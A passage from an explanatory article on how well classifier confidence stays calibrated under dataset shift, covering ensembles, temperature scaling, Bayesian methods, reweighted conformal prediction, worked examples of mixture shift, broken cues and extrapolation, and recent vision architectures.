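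Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of corruption to make 80 corrupted copies of each test set. Each copy has 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 for ImageNet, so small-sample bias in the ECE should be slight. The corruption changes the images but not their correct labels, so this is covariate shift.

### The methods

- Plain softmax uses the network's highest output probability as its confidence.
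- Temperature scaling adjusts the plain softmax confidence with a single number, fitted on clean held-out images.
- Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In this method it stays on during testing too, and the model averages 128 predictions, each with different parts switched off.
- The ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting weights.
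- Variational inference learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, then averages predictions over random draws from those distributions. It is an approximate form of Bayesian inference.
- Last-layer dropout and last-layer variational inference apply the same ideas only to the network's final layer, which makes them much cheaper.

An ensemble of ten networks needs about ten times the computation and memory of one. Dropout needs the memory of only one network, but it is slow because it makes 128 predictions for each answer.

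### How calibration changed with intensity

Accuracy falls a long way over the five intensities. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a single, more recent classifier on corrupted ImageNet falls from 70.4% at the lowest intensity to 63.3%, 56.6%, 45.1% and finally 32.0% at the highest.

Confidence does not fall as much as accuracy. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, used the released predictions to calculate the average ECE at each corruption intensity. For plain softmax on CIFAR-10, it was 4.6% on clean images and rose with intensity to 9.8%, 13.9%, 18.3%, 23.6% and 31.5%.

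The table compares the methods' ECE in percent. The quartiles are across the 80 corrupted test sets and come from Ovadia and colleagues. The averages at intensity 5 come from Krishnan and Tickoo, who trained their own models for variational inference.

| Method | CIFAR-10 lower quartile | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | CIFAR-10 intensity 5 | ImageNet lower quartile | ImageNet upper quartile | ImageNet intensity 5 |
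|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 5.7 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 5.7 | 16.4 | 19.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 18.0 | 19.9 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 16.0 |
| Dropout | 2.1 | 17.4 | 24.1 | 1.7 | 10.9 | 15.3 |
| Ensemble | 3.1 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| Variational inference | 2.9 | 18.7 | 23.9 | – | – | 11.9 |
| Last-layer dropout | 6.9 | 29.2 | 35.2 | 3.4 | 12.3 | 16.1 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 5.8 | 27.5 | 32.7 | 6.5 | 14.8 | 18.7 |

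Temperature scaling, dropout and the ensemble perform similarly where calibration is good, with lower quartiles within 1.0 point of each other on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points on ImageNet. At intensity 5 they are 8 and 7 points apart, respectively, and the ensemble has the lowest error on both datasets. Someone comparing these methods only on clean images would have little reason to spend the extra compute on the ensemble.

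Temperature scaling loses much of its benefit as corruption increases. On ImageNet, it lowers the lower quartile of plain softmax's ECE by 46%, but the average ECE at intensity 5 by only 18%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding reductions are 61% and 37%. A temperature fitted on clean images is far too low for badly corrupted ones.

Even the ensemble is poorly calibrated on some corruptions. At intensity 5 on CIFAR-10, its median ECE over the 16 corruption types is 10.5%, but its ECE is 25.5% or more on a quarter of them.

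Ensembles also did better in later comparisons. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested four methods on CIFAR-10 at intensity 5, and the ensemble had the best accuracy and calibration. BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive method whose members share most of their weights, behaved much like a single network. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), the ECE of one pretrained vision transformer rose from 4% to 10% as ImageNet images became more corrupted, while an ensemble of four stayed at about 1–2%.

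The results for Bayesian methods are less consistent. Variational inference had the best Brier scores on heavily shifted MNIST digits, despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary ones, but Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to make it work on ImageNet. Krishnan and Tickoo got it to work there by starting from an already trained network. They then added a training penalty for confident errors and unconfident correct answers, which reduced the ECE at intensity 5 from 11.9% to 5.4% on ImageNet and from 23.9% to 13.7% on CIFAR-10. Both final ECEs are lower than the ensemble's. However, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) tested small Bayesian networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and concluded that they are not robust to corrupted test images.

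### Text and advertising data

Ovadia and colleagues also trained a text classifier on messages from ten online discussion groups, then tested it on messages from ten other groups and on unrelated sentences. This was semantic shift, because none of the classifier's categories was correct for the new texts. The ensemble was the only method whose predictions were consistently less certain on messages from the new groups. The last-layer methods did worse than plain softmax, with more high-confidence errors.

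For advertising data, the models predicted whether a person would click on an advert. The researchers replaced a growing share of the descriptive features, such as category codes, with random values. The ensemble had the best Brier score at most levels of randomisation, but dropout overtook it when more than 60% of the values were random. The ensemble had no advantage in ECE, with a median of 10.0%, compared with 9.7% for plain softmax and 8.5% for dropout.

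In a 2020 summary of the study, Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado, two of its authors, wrote that temperature scaling often made calibration worse on shifted data. That is true of the advertising data, where it raised the median ECE to 11.3%, but on the corrupted images it usually still improved calibration, but by less.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose three networks classify a badly blurred photograph:

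| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Network B | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Network C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The three networks have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, which average 0.82, but each gives a different answer, so at most one can be right. The ensemble's answer is "cat", with a confidence of only 0.40. On a clear photograph, all three networks would probably answer "cat", and the ensemble's confidence would stay high.

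In general, for $M$ networks that give class $k$ the probabilities $p_1(k), \dots, p_M(k)$,

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_m(k).$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. They are equal if all the members give the same class the highest probability, so averaging lowers confidence only where their top classes differ. This is more common on unfamiliar images, because training pushes all the networks towards the same predictions on the training data, but elsewhere their predictions depend more on their random starting weights.

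Averaging also tends to raise accuracy, because some of the members' errors cancel. Lower confidence and higher accuracy both reduce the signed gap, which helps if the members are overconfident. If they are already calibrated, averaging makes the ensemble underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery (2020) proved a version of this for two-class problems in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*. They also trained networks on CIFAR-100 with mixup, which often causes underconfidence. Averaging the predictions of dropout models trained this way raised the ECE from 4.9% to 9.1%. This effect may explain why the ensemble's lower quartile on CIFAR-10 is slightly worse than that of temperature scaling.

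Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the ensemble members' predictions first and then fitting a temperature to the result. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) also recommends calibrating the ensemble rather than its members. But both recommendations are for familiar data. On unfamiliar data, some underconfidence can help because it offsets the overconfidence that the shift causes, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* reports better results from calibrating the members first.

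Lower confidence does not always mean better calibration on shifted data. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) tested ensembles of approximate Bayesian models on realistic shifts, such as photographs from new wildlife cameras. The ensembles were almost always less overconfident than the corresponding single models, but they were not always better calibrated, and on text classification with transformers they almost never were.

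### When all the members make the same error

Averaging cannot correct a mistake that all the networks share. If the blur makes a cat look like a dog and the three networks predict "dog" with confidences of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88, the ensemble also predicts "dog", with a confidence of 0.90. Networks with different starting weights can still learn the same misleading pattern from the same training data.

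*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this kind of agreement in networks that process linked data, such as readings from connected road sensors. The ensemble members had different weights but made nearly the same predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew. Under covariate shift, the ensemble improved the log-likelihood, a measure of the probability it gave to the correct answers, by less than 3%.

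Large networks may have a related problem. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) grouped networks into several smaller ensembles and measured how much the groups disagreed. The disagreement shrank as the groups grew, because averaging within each group removed most of the differences between individual networks. Wide networks showed a similar pattern, perhaps because a single wide network acts partly like an ensemble.

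### Is one large network as good?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network, so its advantage could come from size alone. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters (pattern detectors) in the plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated at medium and high corruption intensities. The researchers also tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the benefit.

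Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reached a different conclusion by comparing ensembles with single networks that perform equally well on familiar data. They tested 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet on new collections of images with the same classes. Ensembles of four networks were no better calibrated on the new images than single networks that were equally well calibrated on familiar ones.

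In one comparison, an ensemble of four networks and one wider network both had Brier scores of 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.210 on a newer version of it. Compared with a single small network, they also tended to improve on the same images, and their gains on the newer set had a correlation of 0.76.

The two studies can both be right. Doubling a network's width doesn't necessarily make it as good as an ensemble of ten, whereas Abe and colleagues chose a single network that performed as well as the ensemble. They still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a model, because it isn't always easy to train one large network to perform as well.

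Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between members is a special sign of unfamiliar data. Members disagreed more on the new images, but they disagreed almost equally on familiar and new images when the individual networks were equally uncertain about them. The extra disagreement came from the larger number of new images on which each network was already uncertain. Averaging still lowers confidence on those images, but disagreement adds little information about whether an image is unfamiliar.

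Medical images may be an exception. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), three networks marked tumours on 271 brain scans. Severe blur raised disagreement between the networks by 31% but barely changed the confidence of a single network. However, a percentage rise does not show how large the disagreement was, and the corruption made the markings only slightly worse.

### Pictures that belong to none of the classes

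Ovadia and colleagues showed the CIFAR-10 classifiers photographs of house numbers from SVHN (Street View House Numbers). Every label the classifiers could give these photographs was wrong, so the researchers drew histograms showing how many images received each level of confidence.

A histogram can be informative without correct labels. Under the 90% rule, the system would wrongly accept every house number to which it assigns at least 90% confidence, and the histogram shows what share that is. But a model with low confidence on everything would also do well on this test, so readers also need a histogram for familiar images to compare it with.

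The researchers also measured entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads it evenly across all classes. Temperature scaling gave the highest entropy on the house numbers, and the ensemble's was also high.

Higher entropy does not necessarily make unfamiliar images easier to detect. Krishnan and Tickoo measured how well entropy separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 test images. The AUROC was 0.965 for plain softmax, 0.967 with temperature scaling, 0.958 for the ensemble and 0.915 for dropout. Temperature scaling raised entropy but hardly changed how the images ranked by it. The ensemble had the best calibration on corrupted pictures but was slightly worse than plain softmax at separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

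Researchers can calculate accuracy on a mix of familiar and foreign inputs by counting every answer on a foreign input as an error. Ovadia and colleagues did this with DNA sequences, using classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria and a test set that included sequences from 60 others. The classifiers were right about 80% of the time on the familiar classes. The ensemble did best on the mixed set, but fewer than 65% of its answers were right even when its confidence was at least 90%.

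## Why calibration does not carry over: three constructed examples

Most classifiers learn by minimising a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score or the average of $-\log p$ for the correct class. This rewards calibration, but only on the training distribution. Suppose an answer has a true probability $q$ of being correct, and the model gives it a confidence of $p$. Its expected Brier score is

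$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on $p$, so the best score comes from $p = q$. But training minimises an average in which each input $x$ counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data. The part that depends on confidence is

$$\sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\,\bigl(p(x)-q(x)\bigr)^2.$$

If the confidence for an input is wrong by 0.3, it adds 0.09 to the score for that input. The average score over the training data rises by 0.009 if the input makes up 10% of that data, and does not change if the input never occurs there.

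Networks rarely give the true probability for every input, even on familiar data, yet many are well calibrated there. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They prove that a two-class model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment to its output probabilities would lower its expected loss. For example, if only 60% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right, lowering that confidence to 60% reduces the Brier score on those answers by 0.01. A large network could learn such a correction with a few extra layers, so a well-trained one has probably learned it already.

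Simpler models may be unable to fit the true class probabilities. In one example, the inputs of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and those of the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps, so it is badly calibrated even on its own training distribution.

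This result concerns loss and calibration on the same distribution. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply the theory to language models before instruction tuning. They note that low loss on the training text as a whole is not enough, because the argument requires that the loss on each separate test dataset cannot easily be improved. They consider this plausible if the dataset resembles a reasonably large part of the training text.

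### Calibrated only on average

Let $q(x)$ be the true probability that the model's answer to input $x$ is correct. Among the inputs that receive confidence $p$, the accuracy on new data is the average of $q(x)$, weighted by how often each input now occurs:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[\,q(x) \mid \text{confidence}(x) = p\,\bigr].$$

Under covariate shift, the weights change but $q(x)$ does not. If a model gave the true probability for every input, every $q(x)$ in this average would equal $p$. The average would then equal $p$ whatever the weights, so the model would stay calibrated under any covariate shift.

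Real models are calibrated only on average over inputs that receive the same confidence. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to everyone in a group. The group could consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do. The average is then 60%, but it changes if one subgroup becomes more common.

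### Example 1: the mixture changes

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about typed and handwritten forms, always with 80% confidence. It is right on 95% of the typed forms and 65% of the handwritten ones. If the two are equally common, its overall accuracy is 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated. The last column of the table gives the temperature that would restore calibration after the mixture changes.

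| Typed / handwritten | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 80% | 92% | −12 points | 0.57 |
| 50% / 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10% / 90% | 80% | 68% | +12 points | 1.84 |

The model and its accuracy on each kind of form are the same in every row. A temperature fitted on one mixture is wrong for another, which may partly explain why RoBERTa needed such different temperatures on SWAG and HellaSWAG.

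The direction of the calibration error depends on whether the new data are harder or easier. If an office switched from handwritten to typed forms, which are easier to read, the model would be underconfident. Researchers see overconfidence more often partly because they tend to choose hard test sets. HellaSwag is deliberately hard, for example, and blur or noise almost always makes a photograph harder to classify.

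In the table, confidence stays the same because the model gives both kinds of form the same confidence. Now suppose that it classifies 75% of each kind correctly as typed or handwritten. On the even mixture, 75% of the forms it classifies as typed are typed, so the calibrated confidence for those forms is 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 65 = 87.5%. For forms it classifies as handwritten, the calibrated confidence is 72.5%. When 90% of the forms are handwritten, it classifies 70% of them as handwritten, so its mean confidence falls by 3 points to 77%, while its accuracy falls by 12 points.

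If the model could tell the forms apart 90% of the time, confidence would fall by 7.7 points. In general, if it identifies the kind of form correctly a fraction $s$ of the time, confidence falls by $(2s-1)^2$ times the fall in accuracy. Confidence therefore falls less than accuracy whenever the model only partly recognises what makes the new inputs harder.

ECE is zero on the original mixture, so it cannot reveal this weakness. Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure the weakness with the "grouping loss", which for the Brier score is the variance of $q(x)$ among inputs with the same confidence. In the first version of the example, the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225. Researchers don't know $q(x)$ for real inputs, but they can get a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing inputs with the same confidence into regions and comparing the accuracy in each. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used this method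 and found grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, notably on shifted data.

### Repairing example 1: reweight the calibration data

If accuracy on each kind of form stays the same, old labelled data are enough to correct the confidence. Suppose an engineer has 500 old answers about typed forms, of which 475 are correct, and 500 about handwritten ones, of which 325 are correct. In the new mixture, typed forms are 0.2 times as common as before (10% instead of 50%) and handwritten forms are 1.8 times as common. Weighting the old answers by these ratios gives an accuracy of

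$$\frac{0.2 \times 475 + 1.8 \times 325}{0.2 \times 500 + 1.8 \times 500} = \frac{680}{1000} = 68\%,$$

which is the correct figure for the new mixture. The engineer needs to know how common each kind of form now is, but does not need any new answers with labels.

Much of the research on this kind of weighting concerns conformal prediction, a method that expresses uncertainty as a set of possible answers, such as "cat or fox". The engineer gives each held-out labelled example a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and then chooses a threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new input, the set includes every answer whose score is within the threshold. If the new inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones, the set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is. The share of sets that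 contain the correct answer is called coverage.

Like calibration, this guarantee holds only on average. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) reports 90% coverage overall on hospital data, but only 82% for patients with few missing measurements. If those patients became more common, overall coverage would fall.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed how to restore the guarantee by weighting each held-out score according to how much more common its input has become. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by airfoils (wing sections), predicting ranges of values instead of sets of answers. Ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage on familiar test data and 82.2% on a test set they had deliberately shifted. With the correct weights, coverage on the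 shifted set was 90.8%.

In practice, nobody knows the correct weights, so Tibshirani and colleagues also estimated them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability $c$ of being new, that input's weight is proportional to $c/(1-c)$. Coverage with the estimated weights was 91.0%.

Weighting depends on three assumptions:

- The relation between input and answer has not changed.
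- Every kind of input in the new data also occurs in the old data. No weight can make up for a kind with no old examples.
- The weights are accurate.

The variant *KMM-CP* (2026) still needs the first two. Weighting also makes the data less informative, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the result. A common formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, gives about 610 for the 1,000 answers about forms. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calls weighting the standard tool for this problem and describes a more extreme case, in which one group of inputs becomes about 21 times as common. Some guarantees are then only as strong as they would be with a calibration set 21 times smaller.

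Accurate weights are especially hard to get for language models because the range of possible prompts is so large. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) turn each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then train a classifier on these lists to tell old prompts from new ones, and give more weight to the old prompts that most resemble the new ones. They also limit the influence of extreme weights, which could otherwise make the method return every possible answer.

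The test used 17 subjects from MMLU and 16 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Calibrating on one subject and testing on another gave 272 pairs of subjects. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the 90% coverage target on some pairs for every model, and on more than half of the pairs for several models. Weighting raised the median coverage of every model. It helped most where coverage had been lowest, and it made the prediction sets modestly larger.

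However, the method's guarantee is weaker than 90%, by an amount that depends on how differently the model performs on old and new prompts. This shortfall is small only if the model performs similarly on old and new prompts with similar meanings. The method also needs a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new subject to set a threshold. *CoFact*, a related method for checking the factual accuracy of language models, keeps updating its weights as the inputs change.

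### Example 2: a cue stops working

Suppose a classifier decides whether film reviews are positive and relies on the word "masterpiece". In its training data, 90% of the reviews with this word are positive, so it learns to label them positive with 90% confidence. On another website, where people often use the word sarcastically, only 60% of such reviews are positive. The classifier's confidence is still 90%, so its signed gap is +30 points.

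In example 1, the gap could never exceed 15 points in either direction, because any mixture has an accuracy between 65% and 95%. A broken cue can produce a much larger gap. If only 10% of the reviews with "masterpiece" were positive, the gap would be 80 points.

This failure is also harder to detect without labels. If the word is just as common on the new website, the classifier's outputs look the same as before, and weights based on the word's frequency all equal 1, so they change nothing. Weights based on the full text could help if the old data included enough sarcastic reviews and the method that estimates the weights could identify them. But if the same text would have a different correct label on the new website, then $P(y \mid x)$ has changed, and no weighting of the old labels can correct the confidence.

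A cue can also become more reliable, which would make the classifier underconfident. Overconfidence is more likely, because training selects cues that worked unusually well in one dataset, and these will probably work less well in the next because of regression to the mean.

### Repairing example 2: calibrate on several domains

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose checking calibration separately for each source of data, or domain. They imagine a classifier that gives some patients a 90% probability of illness. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95% are. With equal numbers of patients, the classifier is calibrated on the combined data but miscalibrated at each hospital. Wald and colleagues would suspect that it relies on an unstable cue, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. The discrepancy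 doesn't prove this, because a different mixture of patients could also produce it, as in example 1.

Their remedy is to require calibration in every domain at once. A classifier that relies on "masterpiece" cannot meet this requirement if the word is more reliable on some training websites than on others. It has to use other evidence or lower its confidence. Training must also reward accuracy, because a classifier that ignored its input could meet the requirement if positive reviews were equally common on every website.

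Wald and colleagues prove that the remedy works in a simple setting with two classes, where the features of each class follow a normal distribution. Some features have the same relation to the class in every domain, while $d$ others have a relation that varies. If a linear classifier is perfectly calibrated on more than $2d$ sufficiently different domains, it must give the $d$ unstable features no weight. It is then calibrated on every new domain of the same type.

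These are demanding assumptions. With ten unstable features, the theorem needs at least 21 domains, and it assumes unlimited data from each. The unstable features must also vary in reliability across the training domains. If "masterpiece" is equally reliable on all of them and fails only on the new one, the classifier can pass every check and still be wrong. Wald and colleagues consider the theory a motivation for their method rather than a full justification.

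In their experiments, they added a penalty for calibration error in each training domain. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, this raised the accuracy of tumour detection at an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%. Ordinary recalibration on the combined domains raised it to 71.2%, so about half of the gain did not depend on treating the domains separately. On satellite images, the penalty raised accuracy in the worst unseen region from 32.6% to 44.2%, while ordinary recalibration raised it to 33.1%. The method can therefore improve accuracy on new domains, but these results are only indirect evidence about calibration there.

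A model calibrated in each of several domains is also calibrated on any mixture of them, so this remedy can repair example 1 too. The model would have to distinguish typed from handwritten forms and give them 95% and 65% confidence, respectively. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) develops a related approach that seeks calibration within many overlapping groups and allows the relation between input and answer to change. Its algorithm currently predicts quantities rather than classes.

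### Example 3: extrapolation

Suppose a linear classifier scores each film review as the number of positive words minus the number of negative words. It turns the score $s$ into a probability that the review is positive, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a score of 2 gives 88% confidence. If all the training reviews are short, this figure may be well calibrated for them.

A review five times as long, with the same proportions of positive and negative words, has a score of 10 and a confidence of over 99.99%. The implied error rate falls from about 1 in 8 to 1 in 22,000, but the training data contain no long reviews to support this. If long reviews are no easier to classify than short ones, accuracy is still 88% and the classifier is overconfident by 12 points. The gap is as large as in the bottom row of example 1, but reweighting cannot correct it, because the old data contain no long reviews.

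Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that many deep networks behave in a similar way. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score of every class is a linear function of the input. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the score of class $k$ is

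$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The differences between the class scores grow in proportion to $\alpha$, which pushes the softmax confidence towards 100%.

The theorem states that, for almost every input $x$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some $\alpha$ makes the confidence at least $1 - \varepsilon$, and that confidence approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows without limit. It has three conditions:

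- The network is piecewise linear. ReLU networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers qualify, but transformers do not, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.
- No region gives two classes the same weights $v_k$. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly conceivable that a normally trained network would break this condition.
- Inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this. A temperature of 5 would reduce the long review's score of 10 to 2, but a review five times longer again would have a score of 50, which the same temperature would reduce only to 10. By contrast, Hein and colleagues show that if a network's scores depend on the distance from $x$ to each training example and fade to zero as that distance grows, it assigns almost equal probability to every class far from the data.

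### The Bayesian correction

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that averaging over many plausible values of a network's weights can keep its confidence below 100%. If the score has mean $m$ and variance $v$ over these values, the confidence in a two-class problem is approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

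Multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by $\alpha$. The top and bottom of the fraction eventually grow at the same rate, so the confidence levels off. The table applies the formula to the review with a score of 2, using standard deviations of 0, 1 and 3 for that score.

| Input multiplied by | Standard deviation 0 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
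| 1 | 88% | 84% | 72% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 95% | 74% |
| 100 | 100% | 96% | 74% |

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence has a limit below 100% in two-class ReLU networks if the weights follow a normal distribution. This holds even if only the last layer's weights vary, so the method takes little compute. But the limit can be far above 50%. With a standard deviation of 1 in the table, confidence is 96% far from the data, which is higher than near it. Greater uncertainty about the weights lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

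Their experiments show the same trade-off. They trained networks to separate two classes of images, then tested them on random noise multiplied by 100. On four datasets, ordinary networks had a mean confidence of about 99% to 100%, compared with 51% to 68% for networks with a Bayesian last layer. On familiar handwritten digits, however, the Bayesian last layer lowered confidence from 99.9% to 79.4%. It does not change the predicted class, so the network became underconfident unless it got about a fifth of these digits wrong. The proof covers only two classes, and in one ten-class test, a digit classifier with the Bayesian last layer still had 99.9% confidence on very large noise inputs.

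### Mildly shifted data

These theorems explain little about the photographs that Ovadia and colleagues blurred or covered with artificial fog. They describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images because pixel values have a fixed range. Blur and fog also tend to reduce contrast rather than make pixel values more extreme. A changed mixture or an unreliable cue could explain the overconfidence on such pictures without any extrapolation to very large inputs.

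The Bayesian correction doesn't reliably help with mild shifts either. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* describes a network that was 44% accurate on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 pictures with Bayesian averaging and 69% accurate with ordinary training, although averaging had raised accuracy on clean pictures by over 5 points. The paper explains such failures with the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are always black. The weights attached to these pixels don't affect the training predictions, so the data contain no information about them and Bayesian averaging leaves them random. If noise brightens the corners, the random weights distort the prediction. Ordinary training usually pushes these weights towards zero, so the network ignores the corners.

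### Repairing example 3: lower confidence with distance

A more direct repair is to make confidence fall as inputs get further from the training data. Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to assign equal confidence to every class when shown noise images, including versions of that noise altered to maximize the classifiers' confidence. This reduced confidence on both noise and unrelated photographs. The method assumes that noise is a good enough stand-in for the unfamiliar images the classifier will later receive.

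Other methods measure distance explicitly. *Density-Regression* (2024) calls a model distance-aware if its uncertainty reflects how far an input's features (the network's internal description of it) are from those of the training data. Such methods assume that greater distance means lower accuracy, and whether this holds depends on how they measure distance. Moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes many pixel values but not the correct label, while a few pen strokes can turn a 3 into an 8.

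*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) tested several methods of this kind on gradually shifted data and found many of them poorly calibrated. Enforcing distance-awareness more strongly did not consistently improve calibration, perhaps because ordinary geometric distance means little for images. Only SNGP was consistently better calibrated than a measure based on ordinary softmax outputs.

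Even a perfect measure of distance from the training data would not help with the first two examples. The handwritten forms and the reviews containing "masterpiece" can be as close to that data as before, so the model's confidence on them would stay the same.

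## Recent image models that stay calibrated or improve under shift

Some recent image classifiers are almost as well calibrated on shifted images as on ordinary ones, and a few are better calibrated on the shifted images. This is partly because the models are better. But some of them are also underconfident on ordinary images, and a shift usually pushes models toward overconfidence, which cancels that error.

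### Architectures that lose calibration more slowly

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The models in a family share a design but differ in size. Besides ordinary ImageNet photographs, the tests used four less familiar sets:

- ImageNetV2 contains new photographs, collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure.
- ImageNet-C is Hendrycks and Dietterich's set of artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs.
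- ImageNet-R contains cartoons, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet's classes.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that people can classify but that a standard network, ResNet-50, gets wrong.

Calibration error still generally rose with the intensity of the corruption, as Ovadia and colleagues had found, but it rose more slowly in two families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. Most earlier image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across a picture. ViT instead cuts the picture into patches and processes them with the transformer design used in language models. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but uses simpler layers. In both families, corruption changed the ECE much less than it changed the error rate, and Minderer and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice.

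On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the larger models in most families were slightly worse calibrated than the smaller ones, but larger models were usually better calibrated on heavily corrupted images, especially after temperature scaling.

Minderer and colleagues found that models that did well on ImageNet also tended to do well on the unfamiliar datasets. A model that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet was also unbeaten on the other datasets. This seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that calibration on clean images was a poor guide to calibration on corrupted ones, but the two studies varied different things. Ovadia and colleagues mostly kept the network design fixed and compared methods of estimating confidence. A method such as temperature scaling can fit clean images closely without changing how the network responds to blur. Minderer and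 colleagues compared different networks, and a network that recognises objects more reliably can do better on both clean and blurred images.

Satellite and aerial images are a counterexample to the hope that good calibration on familiar data usually carries over to unexpected shifts. On two sets of clean colour images, Lehmann and colleagues found almost the same ECE for models pre-trained on satellite or aerial images (0.023) and models pre-trained on ordinary photographs (0.024). Under moderately heavy artificial cloud, the ECE was 0.44 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, a difference nobody could have predicted from the clean results.

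Small differences in ECE may also matter less than differences in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues calculated the total cost of errors and deferrals for pairs of models. In one pair, a larger ViT had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, and a smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. The larger model had a lower total cost at every deferral rate and error cost they tested.

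### How the same shift can raise or lower calibration error

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) report in *Beyond Overconfidence* that calibration error falls in some models as the pictures become less familiar. They compared three newer models with three older ones, ResNet and the transformers ViT and Swin. The newer models were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with some design features borrowed from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, two transformers that learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures before they learned to classify.

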